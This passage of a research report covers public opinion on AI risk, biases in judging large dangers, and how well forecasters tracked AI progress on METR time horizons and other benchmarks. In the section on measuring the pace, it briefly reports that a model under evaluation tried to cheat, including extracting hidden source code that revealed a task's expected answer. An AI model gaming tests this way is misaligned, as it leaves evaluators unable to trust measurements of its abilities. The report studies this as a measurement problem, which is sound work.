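In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked participants to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most thought that human extinction was bad and that people should try to prevent it. But only about a quarter of a British sample said that the step from 80 to 100 per cent was a larger loss than the step from no catastrophe to 80 per cent.

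This is not necessarily an error. In a world of 8 billion people, the first step kills 6.4 billion and the second another 1.6 billion. Someone who counts only those deaths is sensitive to scope and right to call the first step worse.

Other versions of the question show why people answered as they did. When the victims were zebras, or when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, a little under half said the final step was the larger loss. About half said so after the researchers reminded them that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe but not from extinction. The share rose to roughly three-quarters when the researchers asked participants to assume that survivors would build an extremely good world.

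So some people had overlooked the distant future until someone mentioned it, but around half still disagreed with Parfit after the reminder. They may value future people differently or doubt that the future will be worth much, and information about asteroids or pathogens would not settle those disagreements.

### How worried people are about AI

American polls suggest that many people have noticed the dangers of AI, contrary to Pabo's worry in its simplest form. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys from that year, and in each of them more people viewed AI negatively than positively. He excluded polls of people who had signed up to answer surveys, because these can be very inaccurate. One such poll found that 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when the Pew Research Center put the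 question to a randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3 per cent.

Several of the main results come from Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) and *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the AP-NORC survey that Labow (2026) describes in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

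| Survey | Question | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% more concerned | 9% more excited |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Effect on the United States over ten years | 42% negative | 17% positive |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Effect on people's daily lives | 53% more harm | 34% more good |
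| Pew Research Center, February | Pace of AI progress | 63% too quick | 19% about right, 2% too slow |
| Labow, September | Pace of AI development | 64% too quick | 25% about right, 8% too slow |

The answer options in a survey affect its results. Pew's June question had a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which 37 per cent chose. Its February question let people say they were not sure, and 16 per cent did. The share who thought AI was moving too quickly was almost the same in the AP-NORC poll, so that finding is fairly robust.

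When Quinnipiac asked people how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. A person can reasonably be concerned about a 1 per cent chance of disaster, so this does not mean that 73 per cent expect one. In an earlier poll of 3,008 registered voters, which Jain (2026) discusses in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 27 per cent said AI was likely to cause human extinction.

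The Quinnipiac interviews followed prominent warnings about rogue AI agents, so availability may have raised the survival figure. But the warnings had not changed people's general outlook. In March, 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53 per cent did.

In Pew's longer-running surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022. It jumped to 52 per cent in 2023, by which time ChatGPT had come into wide use, and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since. The jump counts against the idea that fear simply fades as a technology becomes familiar. The plateau fits the claim that capability grows faster than awareness, because AI systems improved greatly in those three years. But the support is weak, because anyone who went from mildly to extremely worried would have given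 Pew the same answer both times.

The United States is also unusual. Gallup asked people in 37 countries about AI, and in 34 of them more adults had positive feelings than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Worry is high in Western countries (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). GZERO Media (2026) describes another survey in which Nigerians were the most optimistic about AI's effect on society, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil, and links their optimism to hopes of economic growth. Some of these optimists may have overlooked the dangers, but others may know about them and think their country has more to gain.

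### Concern, knowledge and priority

People can be very worried about something they know little about. YouGov (2026) asked American adults about nuclear weapons in July. Of these, 72 per cent were concerned about Pakistan having them, but only 34 per cent correctly identified Pakistan as a nuclear-armed country. More people were concerned about Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, than about Pakistan, which did. (YouGov uses an opt-in panel, so its exact percentages deserve some caution.)

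Knowledge of AI is probably uneven too. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of earlier surveys, found that awareness was increasing but varied across the public. Eileen Yam, who oversees Pew's research on science and society, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that her team avoids terms such as "algorithmic bias" because most people do not think about AI constantly. On some questions, about a fifth of people say they are not sure.

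People's most common fears also differ from the ones that preoccupy researchers of catastrophic risk. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans by Anthropic (2026), an AI company, 64 per cent feared that AI would cause job losses and 56 per cent feared that people would come to depend on it for thinking. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own. The majority may well be right, because using AI for fraud or cyberattacks requires no further advance in the technology.

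Voters clearly give AI low priority. Only 6 per cent of those in Jain's poll named it as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction but left it out of their top two, and they made up over nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely.

Saad (2026) reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' concerns before the November 2026 congressional elections. In an AP-NORC survey, living costs ranked well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). Inflation had been Americans' top issue for four years, according to YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026). In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (2026) has found since 2022 that people most often name the cost of living,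 the health service and the economy as important issues.

Rankings of important issues can understate concern about AI. The share of British adults who called employment an important issue rose from 31 per cent in June 2024 to 54 per cent two years later, and some of them may have been thinking of automation. In a US poll mentioned by EconoTimes, 72 per cent opposed an AI data centre in their own community, so people may respond more strongly to a nearby building than to a risk to humanity.

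Scope insensitivity is one possible explanation for why voters who expect extinction rank it below the price of food. They may also think extinction is a century away, have answered a strange question carelessly, or recognise the danger but see no politician who could help. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a better job of handling AI, and in Quinnipiac's, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Pollsters could separate these explanations by asking when people expect the disaster and whether they think a government could prevent it.

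Most people support regulating AI even though they give it low priority. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and Annenberg found that 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. As the psychometric method predicts, people want strict control of a technology that many of them use. Politicians still have little reason to spend effort on such rules because almost nobody votes on the issue, and they have even less reason if a well-funded industry opposes the rules.

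### The expectations gap

People who build AI expect much more of it than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared American adults with staff at Anthropic, which published the report. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, along with some of the figures below.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
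|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (those with jobs) | 75% |
| Say AI cuts a work task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |
| Median growth in US output in 2030, calculated from their answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment, by about the same amount in each group. The public expects future AI to be less powerful than the other group does, but it does not seem to reason differently about the consequences of powerful AI.

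Sacher and colleagues think the difference comes from experience. Staff at an AI company see new systems early and use them heavily. They also have other reasons for optimism, since many took the job because they expected rapid progress, and they may become rich if it happens. The public also expects fast growth, at 5.4 per cent, which would be about twice the usual American rate.

The survey measured beliefs about AI's capabilities, not its dangers. An adult who expects slow progress may be very worried about scams, while an engineer who expects a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 may think the company can manage the risks. If the staff are right about the pace, most Americans will be surprised by how much AI can do, including those who already say it is developing too quickly.

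### Does worry run out?

People may give large dangers low priority because they can only worry so much. The psychologist Elke Weber called this the *finite pool of worry*. In her account of research in the Argentine Pampas, farmers worried less about politics as they worried more about the climate, although the political risk had not fallen. If worry is limited in this way, a war or a recession would make people less concerned about AI, and people would have to divide a fixed amount of concern among several connected dangers when they most needed to think about them together.

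Darrick Evensen, Lorraine Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after the Covid-19 pandemic had begun. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen, and participants considered climate change a bigger threat than Covid-19.

Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues reached a similar result in 2023, using surveys and social media posts. People who became more worried about the pandemic tended to become more worried about climate change as well. Attention to climate change did fall, however, as people posted less about it when Covid-19 dominated the news. The researchers called this a *finite pool of attention*.

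That distinction fits the AI polls well. People can say they are concerned about every issue, but they have to choose when asked for their top two. Governments must also choose how to use limited parliamentary time and money. If attention is the limiting factor, further warnings about AI may do little to raise its priority during a war, even among people who believe them.

### Identity and comprehension

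The legal scholar Dan Kahan offers a different explanation for why facts often fail to change public opinion. In his theory of *cultural cognition*, people form beliefs about risk that fit the values of the groups they belong to.

In a survey of 1,540 American adults that Kahan and colleagues published in 2012, people with higher scores for science literacy and numeracy were, on average, slightly less concerned about climate change than people with lower scores, and more divided over it. If the disagreement came from poor understanding, they should have been more concerned and agreed with one another more. Higher scores went with slightly more concern among people with egalitarian and communal values, and with less concern among those who favoured hierarchy and individualism.

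Kahan argued that this can be sensible for an individual. One person's opinion has no measurable effect on the climate, but a person who voices the wrong one can lose friends. In this report's terms, that is a problem of incentives, and teaching more science would not solve it.

In a later experiment, Kahan and colleagues asked 1,111 people to interpret a table of results that required care with proportions. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did best. When the same figures were about a ban on carrying concealed handguns, numerate people did much better if the correct answer suited their politics, which suggested that they used their skill selectively. But in 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American probability sample. The survey result does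 not depend on this experiment, but it is a correlation and could have other causes. For example, well-read people may follow more partisan news.

Surveys about AI can show whether concern about a danger becomes tied to political identity. In 2025 Pew found that Democrats and Republicans were about equally concerned about AI. Roser reports that by June 2026, 56 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited. The gaps are wider on other questions. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said that AI was developing too quickly. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks very serious.

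Even so, majorities of both parties think AI development is too fast, and similar shares of each want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. They disagree more about environmental harm and competition with other countries, which were already partisan subjects. None of these polls tested whether well-informed people are further apart, so they do not show whether Kahan's finding applies to AI. If it does, it is best to inform people about AI before the parties take firm positions.

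### Politicians and officials

Public misjudgements matter more if the people in charge share them. Lior Sheffer, Peter Loewen and colleagues examined this in 2018 by giving decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to ordinary citizens. Politicians were more likely to continue a failing project because they had already spent money on it, and more likely to favour a policy when the researchers described it as the existing one.

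Wording affects people's attitude to risk. In the standard test of this effect, a disease threatens 600 people, and most participants prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 to a gamble on saving everyone. When the same programme is described as one in which 400 people will die, most prefer the gamble. Politicians are as susceptible as anyone else, so their decision on a pandemic plan may depend on whether an adviser presents it in terms of deaths or survivors.

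Evidence may not correct politicians' prior views. Martin Baekgaard and colleagues asked 954 Danish politicians to compare the performance of public and private service providers. The politicians made more mistakes when the figures contradicted their ideology, and, to the researchers' surprise, additional evidence strengthened the effect of ideology.

Unelected professional officials are also prone to bias. Sheheryar Banuri, Stefan Dercon and Varun Gauri tested staff of the World Bank and of Britain's Department for International Development. The staff made different choices depending on how a question was worded, and were influenced by money already spent. They interpreted data about a minimum wage less accurately than identical data about a skin cream, and their errors were in line with their political views. When some of them discussed a problem together, certain biases appeared to shrink,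 which matters because officials seldom decide alone.

The most direct evidence on scope insensitivity comes from Mattie Toma and Elizabeth Bell, who asked American policymakers and members of the public to value government programmes of different sizes. In the formula above, their results give an a of about 0.33 for policymakers and 0.21 for the public. This means that policymakers valued a programme with ten times the impact about 2.1 times as much, and the public valued it about 1.6 times as much. Policymakers were somewhat more sensitive to scale, but on the same figures they would value a programme with a thousand times the impact only about ten times as much.

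## How well forecasters have tracked the pace of AI

A dated forecast about AI can be checked when the date arrives, unlike a person's worry about it. Forecasting records are therefore a fairly direct test of whether people who follow AI closely can predict its progress. If they can't, the voters and officials who rely on them are unlikely to do better.

### Measuring the pace

The best-known measure is the *time horizon*, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, gives AI systems software tasks that skilled people have also attempted while being timed. For each system, it fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The system's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. GPT-4, released in 2023, has a time horizon of about four minutes.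 Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has one of about five hours.

If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months

horizon = starting horizon × 2^(t/d).

In METR's data for 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew a little over threefold each year. In the data from 2024 onwards, it doubled about every four months, or grew eightfold each year.

These figures are easy to misread. A five-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, measured by how long they take people, and the AI system usually finishes much faster. The people METR timed were new to the code they worked on, so an employee who knew it well would have been quicker. The tasks are also self-contained and can be graded by a computer, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. AI agents do substantially worse when their work is graded on its overall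 quality.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Moving from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

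METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its original suite has few tasks that long. Cheating also makes models harder to measure. When METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

Composite indices avoid relying on one set of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests and can compare models that took different sets of them, provided the sets overlap enough. It covers more than software, but a point on the index has no everyday meaning, unlike an hour of work. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. If so, whether progress looks steady or accelerating may depend partly on the choice of scale.

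### The dispute over the curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons. Such a curve climbs ever faster until it reaches half its ceiling, then slows and levels off. They put this turning point at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared. They presented the result as a sign that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, but accepted that such growth might continue.

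Their curve implies a ceiling that can be checked against later models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes for two leading models released shortly before and after the turning point. If those were about half the ceiling, horizons should have levelled off at between three and four hours. The data that Ge and colleagues used ended with a model released on 19 November 2025, five days before Anthropic released Opus 4.5. In February 2026 METR estimated the horizon of its successor, Opus 4.6, at about 14.5 hours, then lowered the figure to about 12 in March after correcting a mistake in its analysis. The margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the low end is above the implied ceiling.

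Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, in which overall capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning, which means training a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. They dated the turning point for basic models to November 2024 and projected the one for reasoning for June 2026. When several such curves are multiplied, a new one can take off as an old one flattens, so total growth may look exponential until breakthroughs stop. The model plausibly explains past growth, but it is hard to refute because its supporters can credit any further growth to another breakthrough.

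Two months later, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reached a different conclusion, finding strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of its four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to early results and checked how well each predicted later ones. Two straight lines described the results best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. For time horizons, the lines are straight on a logarithmic scale, so they represent exponential growth. The fourth measure, which used unusual machine-learning problems and allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed steady progress.

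Some of the disagreement comes from differences in method. Ge and colleagues measured their curve's errors in units of time, so the few models with the longest horizons largely determined its shape. Epoch AI measured errors on a logarithmic scale, so a 10 per cent error counted equally for weak and strong models. It also tested its curves on data it had held back, while Ge and colleagues judged theirs on the same data they had fitted it to. METR adds that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

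Later results mostly support Epoch AI, at least for work that a computer can check. In August 2025, GPT-5 could complete tasks of about 25 minutes with 80 per cent success. By May 2026, METR had measured 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, more than a sevenfold rise in nine months, although METR had changed its task suite in between. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported continuing gains in abilities useful for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the larger task suite behind that update, on which some abilities were still growing exponentially.

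AI models are still weak at work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that led its capabilities index. These results come from a single round of tests, so they cannot establish how fast the models are improving.

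The recent pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year but expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and could not keep increasing it so fast once it made up a large share of the total.

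### Forecasts from 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for specialists and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars. Participants discussed the questions in teams and tried to change one another's minds. Several questions about AI had answers by mid-2025. The table gives the median chance each group had assigned to what happened.

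| Result by mid-2025 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more. These errors were not independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all the scores. Anyone who did not foresee those improvements would have been wrong on every question.

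Forecasters also underestimated AI's progress in biology. The institute asked 46 biosecurity experts when AI would match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most said no earlier than 2030, but AI had already done so in early 2025.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

AI Digest, which explains AI to a general audience, surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025 about where they expected AI to stand at the end of that year. Epoch AI later analysed the results.

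| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified: software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
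| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| OpenAI raises its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to "high" | "Medium" | 30% likely | Yes |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters predicted most of the test results well but were less accurate about AI's effects outside the tests. They predicted about half the actual revenue of AI companies and about three times the actual level of public concern. The low revenue forecast is striking because the participants were enthusiastic about AI. AI Digest had recruited them mainly through its newsletter and X, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate overall than those who expected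 them later.

On 14 January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the leading 50 per cent time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By 5 March the prediction already looked too low, as Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours by METR's corrected estimate, and had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours.

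Cotra traced the error to a rule of thumb that horizons double twice a year. Starting from five hours, that gives 20 hours after a year, and Cotra had raised that figure slightly. The doubling time since 2024 would have given about 43 hours, and the rate for 2025 alone about 54. Cotra was revising the forecast before its deadline, though, and METR's original tasks could not have shown whether it was right, because they stop being reliable at 16 hours.

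In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel surveyed between 20 April and 11 May predicted the longest horizon at 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. From a starting point of 1.5 hours, the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Mythos measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes, published while the survey was still open, was already above the public's median and close to the other two.

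### Forecasts that were too fast

Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of AI. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who introduced the idea of bounded rationality, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. In April 2025 the scenario *AI 2027* described AI automating AI research within a few years. It predicted that coding agents would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year, but commenters on tdo's post noted in August that the best score was about 75 per cent. One of its curves put the 80 per cent horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. The best measured figure was still only 1.5 hours the following April.

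Many forecasters moved their dates for very advanced AI later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. In a typical case, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, moved one member's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. An automated coder is AI so useful that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

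These records are not a random sample of forecasts. People are more likely to revisit a prediction after a surprise, and AI Digest's respondents chose to take a survey about AI. Even so, underestimates are more common in the recent records, including those of people who expected rapid progress.

### What went wrong

Forecasters with exponential growth bias, which made students badly underestimate an epidemic, would predict growth closer to a straight line. Their errors would grow with the length of the forecast and shrink if they were asked when a number would reach a threshold instead of how high it would go.

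The panel's answers for the end of 2026 do not fit this pattern, because the experts allowed for compounding, though at an out-of-date rate. Their forecast of growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, the same as METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025. Cotra made much the same mistake. Many people in the AI Digest survey also multiplied revenue by two or three, when it grew by a factor of about 4.8.

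A longer forecast from the same panel is harder to interpret. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours at 80 per cent success in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes about 2.4 doublings, or 17 months even at the older pace, which would mean September 2027. It seems more likely that the experts expected progress to slow than that they misjudged compounding, because the question was about time, and people in the experiments handled such questions fairly well.

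Participants in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress in producing cheap green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so general caution about new technologies probably doesn't explain why their AI forecasts were too low. They may have been cautious about AI in particular, which would be understandable after decades of failed predictions like Simon's.

Badly designed questions should cause errors in both directions, mostly where the wording or background information was poor. AI Digest's revenue question gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from several months earlier. Tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure explains only about a fifth of the gap between the forecast and the result. Another question had no answer because OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risk categories.

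If ignorance of unreleased models were the main problem, forecasts would fail soon after a major release, and company insiders would do better than outsiders. There is some evidence of the first effect. The best FrontierMath score was 2 per cent until OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24 per cent, and the survey's organisers had to update their reference figures after people had begun to answer. Researchers would need dated forecasts from insiders to test the second. One such forecast is Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027, a deadline that has not yet passed. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave it a chance of about 6 per cent.

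Anthropic gave METR unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. Because Anthropic has an incentive to keep such evidence secret, officials and independent forecasters have to work from incomplete information, however well they reason.

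The evidence is clearest that forecasters used outdated growth rates, because their own numbers and explanations show it. This could reflect a cognitive limit, if people are slow to give up a familiar rule, or a reasonable choice that turned out badly, since seven years of data are usually a better guide than one.

### Why the dates differ so much

Current forecasts for very advanced AI are decades apart, partly because people are forecasting different things. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), while Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast two other milestones for the AI Futures Project in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

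| Milestone | Requirement | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | A commercial system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Median 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
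| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

A company could automate its own research long before anybody sells an affordable system that outperforms lawyers, accountants and teachers. The panel's question was also about when most panellists would agree that AGI existed. Its medians apply only if this happens before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely. Lifland and colleagues assume instead that nobody deliberately slows AI down much.

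However, definitions cannot explain the whole gap between the forecasts. Top-Expert-Dominating AI requires more skill than the panel's AGI, yet Lifland and colleagues think it may arrive about 20 years earlier. The conditions about cost and commercial sale are unlikely to account for such a long delay.

The two groups also had different evidence, because the panel answered months before METR's report on Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI's contribution had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive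 forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent.

Cotra observes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that naively extrapolating this acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. That outcome depends on whether each improvement in AI research makes the next one come sooner. It is also unclear which measured abilities correspond to which milestones. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that nobody knows what time horizon would make human programmers unnecessary, or whether any would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work, which is closer to what they want to predict but harder to measure.

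The wording of a question can change a forecast even when the meaning is almost the same. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave an even chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The date was 2116 when the survey asked about occupations instead of tasks. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year difference is hard to justify.

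### Very small probabilities

The effect of wording is even larger for unlikely disasters. In a study connected with the 2022 tournament, researchers asked members of the public how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5 per cent when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds after seeing examples of very rare events, a 750,000-fold difference.

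Someone who thinks an event is very unlikely may type 1 or 5 per cent because these feel like small numbers. The examples in the other version make an answer in the millions seem natural, and may push people towards one. Neither format shows people's true beliefs better than the other, and many people probably had no precise estimate before the researchers asked. A government could justify enormous spending or none at all, depending on which of the two figures it chose.

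People who work with probabilities every day may be less sensitive to format, but they still disagree. After months of discussion in the tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent among specialists and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters.

Readers can also misinterpret a carefully worded question. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its expert panel, it asked people to predict how many panellists would eventually choose each of three descriptions of AI progress by 2030. It first reported the answers as if they were the chances of each scenario, but the two can differ. Someone who is 60 per cent confident that progress will be rapid, and expects everybody to recognise it if it is, could predict that close to 100 per cent of panellists will choose that description. The institute corrected its report after critics pointed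 out the mistake.

### Forecasting how risks interact

A person could predict next year's SWE-bench score exactly without knowing whether an AI-assisted attack on a power grid would also stop hospitals and water pumps, because the scores measure one system at a time under conditions its testers control. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy by 2025 had no clear relationship with how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was, so there is also little reason to trust the best short-term forecasters on larger questions.

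In a 2025 pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029. They also estimated how likely extreme events would be if it did, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of Covid-19.

The researchers defined progress by *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as if they were additional computing power. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much power for a given result, effective compute has risen fourfold. A threefold acceleration would mean that growth equal to that of the six years from 2018 to 2024 took only two years.

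The specialists gave this a median chance of 20 per cent, and the superforecasters 8 per cent. When the researchers asked them to suppose that AI could outperform people on month-long, open-ended research projects, the medians rose to 20.5 and 18 per cent. So most of this disagreement was about whether AI would become that capable.

The groups remained far apart on the consequences. The specialists' median probability for each extreme event was above 18 per cent, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume a threefold acceleration, but the gap did not close. Specialists generally took such an acceleration to imply AGI, which they expected to transform energy use. Superforecasters were divided about that, and thought physical limits and human intervention would prevent the worst effects.

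Eighteen people are too few to represent either group, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The superforecasters' answers were also in a range where a change of format might greatly affect them. But the pilot separates disagreement about AI's abilities from disagreement about society's response, which a single date for AGI would combine. New test results could settle much of the first, while the second depends on power supplies, public health and government decisions.

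In the institute's biosecurity study, experts also estimated how progress in AI would affect the risk of an epidemic. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent on the assumption that AI matched the virologists on the troubleshooting test. Their forecast of when AI would do this was wrong by about five years. The predicted fivefold increase in risk is hard to check, because even at 1.5 per cent a year such an epidemic would be expected only about once in 67 years.

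## How governments have responded to fast-moving and connected risks

An accurate forecast is useful only if somebody acts on it in time. Technology tends to change faster than the law and institutions that govern it, a mismatch called the *pacing problem*. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) gives an early example from late nineteenth-century New York, where alternating-current power lines spread without regulation and killed several people.

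A *policy lag* is the time between the first credible sign of a danger and a rule or programme that affects it. The length of a lag does not show what caused it, so the cases below also describe the stages of noticing each danger, understanding it, agreeing on a response and acting.

### Why rules arrive late

Clarke and Whittlestone give several causes of the pacing problem. Companies know more about their technology than regulators do, and their higher salaries attract many of the best people. Interest groups lobby to keep subsidies and tax loopholes that benefit them. Finally, governments need to anticipate a technology's effects, because changing course is expensive once those effects are obvious. This difficulty is known as the Collingridge dilemma.

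Procedure also slows governments' responses. To make a rule, an American agency must normally publish a draft, invite and respond to comments, and then defend the rule in court, which can take years. Some of this delay is deliberate, to give people a chance to object.

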